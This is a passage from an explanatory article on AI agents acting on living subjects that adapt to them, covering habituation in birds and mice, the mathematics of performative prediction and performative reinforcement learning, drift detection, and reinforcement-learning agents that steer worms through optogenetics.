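# AI agents acting on living systems that adapt in response to them

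## What changes when the thing being controlled can learn

An artificial agent is a system that observes something, chooses an action and observes again. Engineers developed most of the theory of these agents on machines and simulations, such as robot joints and board games. Agents now also act on living subjects. Collars train cattle to stay inside a virtual boundary, and phone apps choose when to prompt a person to walk. A living subject habituates, learns or evolves in response to the agent's actions, so the data the agent learned from gradually stop describing the subject.

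### A cannon, a camera and a field of geese

Bird scaring is a simple case. A gas cannon ignites propane to make a bang like a gunshot. Sørensen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of farmers’ experiences with deterrence methods*, interviewed 54 Danish farmers who had trouble with wintering barnacle geese. The farmers ranked gas cannons and recorded scare sounds among the longest-lasting deterrents they had tried. These typically worked for 7 to 21 days before the geese got used to them, while scarecrows and flags worked for 4 to 6 days. The figures come from farmers' recollections rather than counts of geese, though the interviewers checked them against published trials.

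Suppose a farmer connects the cannon to a camera and a program that learns when to fire. On the first morning the camera shows two hundred geese, the program fires, and the field stays empty until noon. The program records a success, and after a week it has recorded dozens. In the third week the geese fly up, circle once and land again. The image before the bang and the bang itself are the same as on the first morning, but the geese respond differently, probably because the program has already fired the cannon fifty times.

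A program that averages over its whole log will keep rating the cannon highly for some time, because early successes outnumber recent failures. A program that gives recent entries more weight will detect the decline sooner, and may well respond by firing more often. That probably speeds up the decline, since animals tend to habituate faster when a stimulus comes at shorter intervals.

Researchers have worked on systems similar to this imaginary program. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental study of acoustic bird repellents for reducing bird encroachment*, put a camera and bird-recognition software in a pear orchard in Nanjing and had the software switch on a loudspeaker when birds appeared. *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (2025) proposes a drone that learns to drive deer off farmland, mostly by practising on simulated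 deer. That practice can prepare the drone for habituation only if somebody programmed the simulated deer to habituate.

### The terms, and the assumption underneath them

In the goose example, the agent is the program with its camera and cannon, and the subject is the flock. Each camera picture is an observation, and firing or holding fire is an action. A reward is a number that scores the result, such as the hours without geese minus a penalty for gas and noise. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, whether a line of fixed code ("fire if there are more than ten geese") or a large neural network. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to maximize total reward over time. The usual total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

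An agent works in a closed loop when its next action depends on the subject's latest response. The camera-triggered loudspeaker in the pear orchard worked this way. Chen and colleagues compared it with an open-loop loudspeaker, which ran around the clock regardless of what the birds did.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumption behind standard RL. The world has a state s, which contains everything about the past and present that helps to predict the future. Given s and an action a, the next state s′ follows a fixed probability distribution, p(s′ | s, a). The same action in the same state therefore has the same odds of each outcome on the first day and on the thousandth. Trial and error is useful because these odds stay fixed, so last week's result is evidence about what will happen today.

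Animals do not strictly violate the assumption. If the state included each goose's memory of past bangs, the odds could be fixed again. But the camera does not show memory. Write o for what the camera shows and m for the memory. An agent that picks its actions from the current picture alone can learn from its log only

P(o′ | o, a) = Σₘ P(o′ | o, a, m) · P(m | o),

which is the response averaged over all the memories that geese looking like this might have. The first factor on the right describes geese, and can stay constant. The second is the share of geese with each memory, and it depends on how often the agent has fired. A change of policy therefore changes the odds that the agent had taken for a property of the world.

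This situation is usually called partial observability, and Vernade and colleagues describe two ways of handling it. The agent can keep a running probability estimate of the hidden state, or it can feed a summary of recent history into its policy. The agent then uses its log of its own cannon's bangs as a substitute for the geese's memory, which it cannot observe. The log is incomplete, though, because the same geese may have heard the neighbour's cannon.

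Bandits need a larger change. A bandit is a simple RL method that repeatedly chooses among options and usually ignores how a choice affects later rounds. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) proposed a version in which options can lose their effect with use and recover it with rest. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) extended it to trials of health prompts. In the 2025 model, each action has a hidden state x that changes by a rule, x′ = h(x, used or not), and the expected reward depends on x. An agent that ignores these changes may fall behind the best possible schedule by an amount that grows in proportion to time. The model assumes that h is known, but nobody seems to have written it down for geese and cannons.

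### How living subjects change

Habituation is a weakening of response to a repeated stimulus, which partly recovers when the stimulus stops. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, give the example of a cat that turns toward a ringing bell, turns less as the ringing continues, and may turn again after a mouse runs past. The decline isn't explained by tired muscles or dulled hearing. In 1966 Thompson and Spencer listed nine regularities of habituation across many species, and several matter for how an agent schedules its stimuli. Responses decline faster when stimuli are frequent or weak. Rest restores the response, but it declines faster with each new series of stimuli after a rest.

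A later result complicates the advice to space things out. Davis reported in 1970 that rats habituated faster while startling sounds came at short intervals, but when all the rats then took the same test, those that had heard the sounds at long intervals had lost more of their response. An agent that judges each schedule by the responses it records during that schedule could therefore misjudge which has the greater lasting effect.

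In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026) showed mice a black disk sweeping overhead like a bird of prey, 130 times in nine minutes. The disk was almost invisible at first, and its contrast rose step by step. Afterwards the mice froze in 30% of full-contrast trials, against 93% for mice that had seen no disks, and the effect was still there a week later. In an arena with different walls and floor, the habituated mice froze about as often as untreated ones, but the habituation returned when they went back to the first arena. An experimenter who moves animals to a fresh pen for testing could therefore miss habituation entirely. A cautious scaring device might also follow a similar protocol by design, starting quietly and getting louder as the birds come back, and so might habituate the birds it is meant to scare.

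Wild birds show the same decline on slower schedules. *Simulated Birdwatchers' Playback Affects the Behavior of Two Tropical Birds* reports that wrens responded less and less to song playback that came only once a day for 20 days, and one group built its nest about ten metres from the speaker. In *Variation in neophobia among cliff swallows at different colonies*, swallows stopped reacting to a single alarm-call recording after several days. The next year the researchers rotated three recordings, and habituation was less obvious. In *Evaluating Aversion to Eye‐Like Stimuli as a Foraging Deterrent*, researchers offered each of 15 gulls a food box with eyes on it three times. As a group, the gulls were less wary of the eyes by the second showing, though not clearly so by the third. Individuals differed, with seven of the 15 never pecking the box, so a policy fitted to the average gull would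 suit few of the birds.

Sensitisation is the opposite of habituation: the response increases after strong or novel stimulation. Loud background noise, for example, makes rats startle more. Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970 that both processes run at once and that behaviour reflects their sum. Sensitisation tends to dominate early, as *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* describes, so responses can rise before they fall. An agent trained on the first few days of a strong stimulus may see an effect that seems to be growing.

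Subjects can also learn by association that one event predicts another. This happens in classical conditioning, as when Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that had regularly come before food. A deterrent can come to attract animals in the same way. A researcher named Steensma told the local newspaper Niagara Now, in *‘Bird bangers’ least effective choice long-term, researchers say*, that cannons seem almost to call birds in, because the birds learn that the noise marks where the fruit is. Steensma mentioned "some evidence" for this, and an interview remark is weak support, but the mechanism is ordinary associative learning.

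Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in the 1890s led to the law of effect: an animal tends to repeat actions that bring satisfaction and stop those that bring discomfort. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, traces reinforcement learning back to this work. So the loop can contain two trial-and-error learners, each part of the other's environment. For example, while the program learns when to fire, the geese learn that they can eat the winter wheat if they stay through the bang.

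*Comparative cognition for conservationists* recommends varying a deterrent's cues and their timing to slow habituation, but warns that even varied deterrents fail unless something unpleasant follows. A National Academies Press review of airport bird control describes a test on gulls at landfill sites in which distress calls were among the most effective methods, but did worse than methods with lethal consequences once the researchers accounted for habituation. Rewards also lose their effect with repetition. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies the list of regularities to rewards and predicts that an animal able to earn one every 10 seconds will slow down more within a session than an animal able to earn one every 100 seconds.

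Social learning, change of preference and evolution fit less easily into a model of one subject with one memory. In social learning, an animal learns from others, so a goose that has never heard the cannon may learn to ignore it from a flock that already does. Preferences change when, for example, a listener comes to like the music that a recommender keeps supplying. The recommender's score may then rise even though it does not serve the listener's earlier tastes, and it is not obvious which tastes should count. Evolution can change a population without changing any individual. A drug kills the susceptible cells and the resistant ones divide, so the next dose acts on a different population, and pausing the drug may not bring the old one back.

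### Fast subjects and slow retraining

Qi's mice changed within nine minutes, and the farmers say geese take one to three weeks to get used to a cannon. Some bacteria can divide in under half an hour, so resistance can spread through a culture in days, while a comparable shift in a deer herd would take many years. How much these times matter for the agent depends on how often it is retrained.

If the subject changes in days and the engineers retrain once a year, the policy is out of date for most of its working life. The yearly log also mixes fresh subjects with habituated ones, so it doesn't describe either group accurately. If the subject changes over a season and the engineers retrain nightly, every new model fits the previous night's data well, and nobody will notice that the cannon has lost half its effect since October unless they compare today's birds with October's. When the subject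 changes about as fast as the engineers retrain, the agent can end up switching back and forth between methods. It drops the cannon for distress calls, the geese become wary of the cannon again while they get used to the calls, and the agent returns to the cannon.

A policy that takes recent history as input can adjust between retrainings, but it has learned to do so only for the kinds of change in its training data.

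### Change that would have happened anyway

Agent-caused change is the difference between what the subject does now and what it would be doing had the agent never acted. Everything else is outside change, such as weather, ageing or the arrival of new animals. Vernade and colleagues give a pure case of outside change in a simulated running robot. They trained a policy, then halved the friction in the robot's joints, and its running got much worse. The policy had not brought this on, and pausing it would not have put the friction back. Habituation calls for a different remedy, since a pause may restore some of the response while retraining on the latest data may only speed up the chase. (Performative prediction, the formal theory of models that change their own data, makes this distinction precise.)

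The two kinds of change are hard to separate in geese. Sørensen and colleagues note that geese short of energy in harsh weather take more risks, so a cannon can fail in a cold week even if the birds have not habituated to it. They also describe a study of GPS-tagged geese in one Danish municipality, where scaring reached only a small share of the local birds. New geese that had never experienced it soon landed, and camera counts cannot be used to distinguish such arrivals from geese that have habituated.

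A comparison group is the usual answer. Qi's control mice spent the same nine minutes in the same arena with a blank screen, which rules out familiarity with the arena as the explanation. In the field, an agent can withhold the bangs on randomly chosen mornings. Comparing those mornings with the others shows how one more bang affects geese that have already heard fifty. To learn how the geese would behave if they had heard none, the farmer needs a separate group that the agent has left alone.

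### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to any agent that acts on a living subject, and the pear orchard can serve as a trial run.

The agent controlled only when the loudspeaker sounded. Its software had learned to recognise birds, but it did not learn from their reactions.

Chen and colleagues counted pecked pears and passing birds, so any habituation in the birds has to be inferred. But they did see birds gather near the always-on loudspeaker in the last four days without apparent fear.

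The study could hardly have detected the change. In a 12-day trial that swapped the devices between two plots after four days with neither running, birds pecked 24 pears under the camera-triggered device and 29 under the always-on one. That five-pear difference is much smaller than the difference between the plots on the days without devices, when birds pecked 48 pears in one and 12 in the other. (The reported total for those days is 52, but the trial's own table adds up to 60.) In the plot with less damage, birds then pecked 17 pears in four days with the always-on device running, more than they had with no device. Either habituation or riper fruit would explain that increase.

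The grower may have saved some pears. The birds lost food, but a loudspeaker doesn't trap them as nets can. Chen and colleagues mention that nets often catch rare species. The trial measured the damage to the pears but not the effect on the birds' welfare.

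## Performative prediction: the mathematics of models that change their own data

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app after a concert. The app recommends the fastest road, the drivers all take it, and it is no longer the fastest. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions performative, after the philosophers' term for utterances that perform an action rather than describe it, such as "I apologize".

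Acting on a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, contrast two hospital models. One predicts death, and its forecasts are self-fulfilling because doctors may withdraw treatment from patients with a poor forecast, who then die. The other predicts readmission, and its forecasts are self-negating because the hospital gives high-risk patients extra follow-up care, so fewer of them come back.

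The mathematics comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which is about predictive models trained on past data and then deployed. The same mathematics applies to agents if we treat each deployment as an action.

### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples z = (x, y), pairs of features and an outcome, come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after somebody deploys the model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on one example, its performative risk is

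PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

This is the average loss on the data the model produces. θ appears twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the data.

A performatively optimal model θₒ has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model θₛ is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. In symbols, θₛ is the value of θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θₛ).

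Stable models matter because engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining on the latest batch. Each new model θₜ₊₁ then minimises the loss on data from D(θₜ), and this process can settle only at a stable model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an engineer can check whether a model is stable using only that model's data. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

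### An app that forecasts walks

Suppose an app tells each user every morning how likely they are to take a long walk that day. The forecast depends only on whether the user has a dog, with x = +1 for dog owners and x = −1 for everyone else. The forecast is 1/2 + θx, and the true chance of a walk is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x. μ is how far having or not having a dog shifts the true chance from 1/2 when the app tells everybody 50%, and ε is how strongly users react to the forecasts. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a walk, 0 for none). Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematics for a biased coin.

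With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, users drift toward whatever the app tells them. The best fit to the current data is the current slope, so each retraining sets θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.26, then 0.278, and converges to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.286.

| Model | Forecast for dog owners | True chance for dog owners | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.2 | 70% | 76% | 0.186 |
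| θ = 0.26 | 76% | 77.8% | 0.173 |
| θ = 0.278 | 77.8% | 78.3% | 0.170 |
| θ = 0.286 (stable) | 78.6% | 78.6% | 0.168 |
| θ = 0.5 (optimal) | 100% | 85% | 0.150 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, but it isn't the best model. With a true chance p and a forecast q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how far off the forecast is. For the stable model, the second term is zero and the first is 0.168. The optimal model gives dog owners a 100% chance of walking, which is wrong and makes the second term 0.0225. But the exaggerated forecast pushes people's true chances of walking toward 0 or 1, which lowers the first term to 0.1275 and the total to 0.15.

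Substituting the true chance into the loss gives PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.5. Even if the engineers started at 0.5, retraining would move the value to 0.35, then 0.305, and gradually back to 0.286.

The gain in accuracy comes with less walking among users without dogs. They walk on 30% of days when the app predicts 50% for everybody, on 21% under the stable model and on 15% under the optimal one. Part of the optimal model's accuracy comes from discouraging the people who were least likely to walk, which is a small example of an influence incentive. Performative risk measures only accuracy and doesn't account for whether walking benefits the users.

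If users react against the forecast, with ε = −1.2, those told they are likely to walk feel they can skip it, and those told they are unlikely to walk try to prove the app wrong. Retraining from 0 gives 0.2, −0.04, 0.248, −0.098 and 0.317. A stable model exists at 0.091, but each round lands 1.2 times as far from it as the last. The swings stop growing only when a user's chance of walking reaches 0% or 100%. After that, the app alternates between θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.4, with a loss above 0.8 in every round. Telling everybody 50% would have given a loss of 0.25.

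### Why retraining settles, and why it may not

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under conditions on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity. If the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness. The slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes by at most β when an example or the parameters change by one unit.
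- γ, the strong convexity. The loss curves upward everywhere, with a curvature of at least γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in RL.)

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The slope of the average loss then changes by at most βε, and since the curve's curvature is at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is less than one, each retraining shrinks the difference between successive models. In the walking app, β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges if the size of ε is below 1, which is consistent with the swings at −1.2.

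Each assumption is needed. If the loss has no curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of its range to the other. Perdomo and colleagues use the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y = εθ. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. If the loss isn't smooth, a slight shift in the data can change its slope by a lot, with the same result. And if the data jump when the model changes slightly, there may be no stable model. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it predicts less, no prediction is the best one for the data it produces.

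Such jumps are common when decisions depend on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes Wisconsin schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the students' real chance jumps at that threshold. The paper also cites a 2026 proof that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as solving a class of problems with no known fast method.

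Their own solution is to use a random mixture of models instead of a single one. They show that if an algorithm has no regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then a random mixture of the models it has produced is approximately stable, whatever the distribution map. In the cutoff example, retraining on the latest batch makes the model swing between 0 and 1, with a loss of 1 every round. Retraining on all the data so far keeps it near 1/2, with a loss of about 1/4, and no fixed model would have done better on the same data. A goose-scaring program that averages over its whole log is slow to respond to habituation, but this also keeps it from overreacting to changes it caused. The guarantee is fairly weak because it doesn't imply that the loss is low or that the subjects have stopped adapting.

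A stable model can be at most 2Lε/γ away from an optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the walking app, this bound is 0.3 and the true distance is 0.21. The bound grows with ε, so it is useful mainly when the subjects hardly react.

### Populations that remember

All of this assumes that the map D stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues state that the same model, deployed at two different times, "must induce the same distribution". This assumption fails within weeks for a gas cannon used to scare geese, because the geese are new to the noise in October and habituated to it by November, even if the firing policy stays the same.

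Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, d′ = Tr(d; θ), so the next distribution d′ depends on the current distribution d as well as on the model θ. In one of their examples, the population moves only part of the way toward its new response each round, d′ = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ). In another, several groups react to models of different ages because news of each new model reaches them at different speeds.

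Memory makes the general condition for convergence stricter. Brown and colleagues require ε < 1/(1 + β/γ), where ε now bounds the reaction to the previous state as well as to the model. When β = γ, the limit on ε is 1/2, compared with 1 without memory. They use an outcome that follows d′ = 1 + εd + εθ to show that the stricter limit is necessary. Past reactions add to present ones, so retraining diverges when ε is between 1/2 and 1, although it would converge if the population had no memory.

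Memory can also help. If the walkers with ε = −1.2 move only halfway to their new response each round, retraining gives 0.2, 0.08, 0.092 and 0.091, and the swings die out. If users react at once, the engineers could get the same damping by moving the model only halfway to each new fit.

Brown and colleagues also analyse keeping one model in place until the population has settled and only then retraining. This requires less retraining, and they prove that it converges under suitable conditions. With the contrary walkers, however, the swings would return, because the walkers would have reacted fully by the time the engineers retrained. Whether an operator should let a subject settle before updating therefore depends on whether the subject's reaction overshoots.

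*Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (Galatolo and Lippi, 2026) gives a related result in control theory for a neural controller that keeps learning from a physical system while steering it. Under certain conditions, the controller and the system converge together from nearby starting points if the learning steps are small enough. The loss need not be convex, but the system must settle into a unique pattern of behaviour under each fixed controller. This is easier to verify for a noisy spring than for an animal.

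### When the model is a policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to agents that choose sequences of actions. The agent's policy π changes both the rewards in the environment and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. V(π′, π) is the total reward from running policy π′ in the environment that π creates. A policy π is optimal if it maximises V(π, π), and stable if no other policy π′ makes V(π′, π) greater than V(π, π).

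The goose cannon shows that a stable policy can earn much less than the best one. Suppose the cannon fires at a fraction f of goose landings, and each bang clears the field with probability 1 − 0.8f once the geese are used to that rate. If clearing the field earns a reward of 1 and each bang carries a penalty of 0.1, the average reward per landing is f(1 − 0.8f) − 0.1f. When the agent fires at every landing, the geese come to leave at only 20% of bangs. The expected reward from each bang still exceeds the penalty, so retraining keeps the agent firing every time. That policy is stable and earns 0.1 per landing. Firing at 56% of landings would earn 0.25, because the geese would still respond to 55% of bangs. But an agent retrained on such responsive geese would learn to fire at every landing, and the geese would then respond less often.

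Most of this literature nevertheless studies retraining. Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if a regularisation term keeps the policy from changing too sharply and the environment does not react too strongly. They tested it on a simulated grid. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) also lets the environment depend on its own previous state, much as chatbot users might adapt to a new version over weeks, so it comes closest to modelling a subject with a memory. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the earlier algorithms all aim at stable policies, which may be suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimum. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies mixtures of policies without limiting how strongly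 the environment reacts. It finds that stability is a fundamentally different notion in RL, where the rewards and the transitions each respond to the policy.

An alternative is to include the geese's memory in the state and use ordinary RL, as bandit models of habituation do. This is probably better when somebody knows how the memory works. Performative RL requires less knowledge but usually guarantees only stability.

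### Change that the model only partly causes

Geese also respond to cold weather, and people walk less in the rain. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix the two kinds of change:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Pₜ is a distribution that changes for reasons other than the model, and αₜ is the share of the data at time t that comes from Pₜ. The stable and optimal models now change over time too, so Lee and Zrnic measure an algorithm by its regret, the extra loss it accumulates compared with those changing models.

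An outside share makes retraining steadier because only the remaining share reacts. The condition for convergence loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest outside share over the period. If a quarter of the contrary walkers never opened the app but still appeared in its data, each swing would be 0.9 times the last instead of 1.2 times, and retraining would settle. However, the outside share may itself change. The regret of retraining grows with the total distance that the stable model moves, so retraining works well when drift is slow but badly when it is erratic.

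Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit records from 30,000 people, some of whom adjusted their features to get a more favorable prediction. Increasing the outside component's share reduced regret when that component was fixed, but increased regret when it changed at random each round.

The mixture is a weighted average of two distributions, one for the group that reacts and one for the group that doesn't. This suits an app with inactive users but is less suited to geese. A cold week changes how the same birds respond to the same cannon, and a weighted average can't easily represent that interaction between weather and cannon.

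### Measuring the effect

A log from a single model is not enough to measure how strongly users react. In the walking app, engineers can use it to find the slope μ + εθ, but not μ and ε separately. They can find both by comparing two models. If the slope is 0.2 when θ is 0 and 0.26 when θ is 0.2, then μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.3, and the engineers can calculate the optimum. This works only if nothing else changed in between and the users have finished reacting. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a general version, in which engineers treat the prediction as one more input when they model the outcome. Its guarantees fail if the deployed model's predictions are a continuous, deterministic function of the features, because the predictions in the log then don't vary independently of the features.

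Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, deliberately created that variation in an experiment on web search. They did so to measure performative power, the largest average change in users' behaviour that a platform could cause by acting differently. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared, choosing at random for each search between the normal page and six alterations. From September 2023 to January 2024 they recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 volunteers and kept 45,625 for analysis, nearly all from Google.

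The top result drew 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On the 3.2% of pages where a shopping box normally appears, moving the top result down one place and showing ads and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%. Earlier, *Performative Power* (2022) derived a much smaller absolute effect from existing data on search advertising. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, which is still a 21% increase.

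Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also noticed that the first result got the most clicks on average under every ordering they tried. All the orderings were therefore close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked pages by clicks could settle on any of them, and the resulting click data would support that ordering, even though there were signs that Google's own order reflected relevance better than the others.

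The experiment measures an immediate reaction. Its estimates assume that the arrangement on one search does not affect behaviour on the next. To make this plausible, the researchers kept the changes small and gave a repeated query the same arrangement each time. (The European Commission had looked at an experiment on Bing with larger changes, which stopped after a week because the results had become noticeably worse.) After five months of consistently poor rankings, people might learn to scroll further down or change search engine, but this design could not have shown that.

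Detecting model-caused change in a running system is harder. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call this change performative drift and change from other sources intrinsic drift. Their detector, CheckerBoard, replaces the model's predictions with a preset pattern. It divides a feature's range into bands, predicts one class in some bands and the other class in the rest, and swaps the two classes after a set number of examples. If the predictions attract or repel particular examples, the density of examples should rise or fall with the pattern.

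CheckerBoard worked well on simulated streams when the effect was strong. In one set of tests with self-negating feedback, it flagged drift in all runs at one strength, in 50% at a tenth of that strength and in 4% at a hundredth. It also flagged drift in 10% of runs with no effect, and this false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20% across the experiments. When Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to real datasets, the detector was nearly perfect on loans and drinking water but missed the feedback in credit card records, where only 0.172% of cases were fraud. They knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift to test it on.

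The older detector DDM, which monitors a model's error rate, missed the drift in every test because the feedback did not raise the error. The walking app's loss likewise falls in every round of retraining, while the people without dogs walk less and less. Another older method, ADWIN, did better than CheckerBoard in some tests, but it cannot distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift. Once the model and the population reach a stable state, the data stop changing and no drift detector can find anything, although behaviour may be far from what it was before. Only a comparison with people who never had the app would reveal that change.

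CheckerBoard also requires an operator to make wrong predictions on purpose, which may be unacceptable in a hospital. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) instead aims to build a classifier that keeps working despite the drift.

### One subject with a memory

Much of the theory relies on D(θ) describing a population. To find the optimal model, for instance, Lee and Zrnic propose deploying two slightly different models on two halves of the population and moving toward the better one. An operator with a single cow can only try the two models one after the other, and the first will have changed the cow before the second is deployed. Lee and Zrnic also analyse a method that needs only one model at a time, but it learns more slowly and, like the first method, assumes that today's data do not depend on yesterday's model.

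The version with memory fits better, but its state is the distribution of the data, which may not contain the memory. Because the mice's habituation to the overhead disk depended on the arena, two groups of mice could produce identical data today and different data tomorrow under the same policy. Rest after habituation causes a similar problem, because a rested animal may respond as strongly as a fresh one but habituate faster. In both cases, no fixed rule determines tomorrow's data from today's. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that such a rule exists even for its own population, and suggest reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

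These results also assume that if the operator keeps one policy in place for long enough, the population approaches the same final state wherever it started. Habituation that wears off with rest might come close to meeting this assumption. But a goose that has learned it can keep eating despite the noise may not forget it, and resistant cells can persist after the drug is gone. Two subjects under the same policy can then end up in different states because of earlier interventions, so the long-run loss that defines the best policy has no single value.

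## Reinforcement learning that steers worms and fish

Researchers have tested most of the theory of performative prediction in simulation, but laboratory animals allow a more direct test. An RL agent can steer a single worm or a small school of fish while a camera records every response, and the recording could show the animals changing as the agent acts on them. So far, researchers have mostly measured whether the steering works, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes.

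### A light switch for a worm's neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. In *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan (2024) connected an RL agent to the worm's nervous system through optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. In some genetically modified lines, blue light activated the neurons, and in others green light silenced them. The agent had to steer a worm from the centre of a four-centimetre arena to a target, and its only control was a lamp that it could switch on or off three times a second.

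A camera took three pictures a second, and software extracted six numbers from each one. Two were the worm's coordinates relative to the target. The other four were the sines and cosines of two angles, the direction of the body and the direction of the head relative to the body. The agent received these numbers for the last five seconds, or 15 pictures, which makes 90 inputs. The reward for an action was the distance that the worm moved toward the target over the next five seconds,

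rₜ = d(t) − d(t + 5 s),

where d is the distance to the target. Within about 0.6 mm of the target, the agent received a fixed reward instead.

Deep RL usually needs far more trial and error than live worms can provide, and no simulation of *C. elegans* is good enough for training. Li and colleagues therefore trained the agents offline, on recordings. For each line, they filmed worms for five hours under a light that came on at random in 10% of seconds, with a new worm about every 20 minutes. This gave about 15 worms and 1,800 one-second flashes per line. During training, they randomly shifted and rotated the recorded tracks so that the agents trained on worms in many positions and directions.

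Training was unstable, and an agent that had been improving could suddenly get much worse. Checking each version on live worms would have taken many times more data than the training itself. Li and colleagues instead trained 20 agents independently on the same recordings and switched the light on when the agents' average probability for doing so reached one half. They used 30 agents for the three lines with the least stable training. They repeated the process three to five times per line and picked the final ensemble by looking at plots of its strategy, which left some room for human judgement.

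Each test lasted 10 minutes, with 10 worms per condition. One control group received no light, and the other received random light for the same share of the time. In five of the six lines, worms steered by the agent got closer to the target than either control group.

| Line | Neurons affected | Effect of light | Steered to target? | Reached food past obstacles, with agent and without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
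| 1 | AIY interneurons | Activates | Yes | 11 of 20, 0 of 20 |
| 2 | One AWC neuron | Activates | Yes | 13 of 20, 2 of 20 |
| 3 | Several types | Silences | Yes | 2 of 20, 0 of 20 |
| 4 | All neurons | Silences | Yes | Not tested |
| 5 | IL1 and PQR | Activates | Yes | Not tested |
| 6 | Motor neurons of the ventral cord | Activates | No | Not tested |

For line 1, the agent did as well as a hand-designed steering rule that Ramanathan and other colleagues had published in 2012. For line 4, the light froze the whole worm, and the agent used the increased movement that followed each freeze.

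Policies trained on one line of worms did not always work on another. Light mostly made line 1 worms go forward and line 2 worms reverse. When the line 1 agent steered line 2 worms, their closest approach to the target averaged 1.48 cm, compared with 0.28 cm for line 1 worms. This was worse than with random light and seemingly worse than with no light, though the last difference could be chance (p < 0.08). The agent thus tended to drive line 2 worms away from the target. A policy that is no longer updated could do the same to an animal whose response reversed during its lifetime, as when birds learn that a scaring device marks where the fruit is. Line 3 worms, however, did better with the line 2 agent than with their own, perhaps because line 2 responded more strongly to light and so gave cleaner training data.

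### Misplaced targets and paper obstacles

Li and colleagues also tested whether the worms still used their own senses while the agent steered them. They placed a worm on one side of the arena and a drop of bacteria, its food, on the other, then ran the agent for 20 minutes with a target at or near the food. When the target was half a centimetre from the food, the worms left the target area and reached the food in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 0 of 10 without the agent. The paper gives this count for both line 1 and line 2, although its p-value for line 2 (0.0053) fits 6 of 10 better. With targets a centimetre or more from the food, the agent's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

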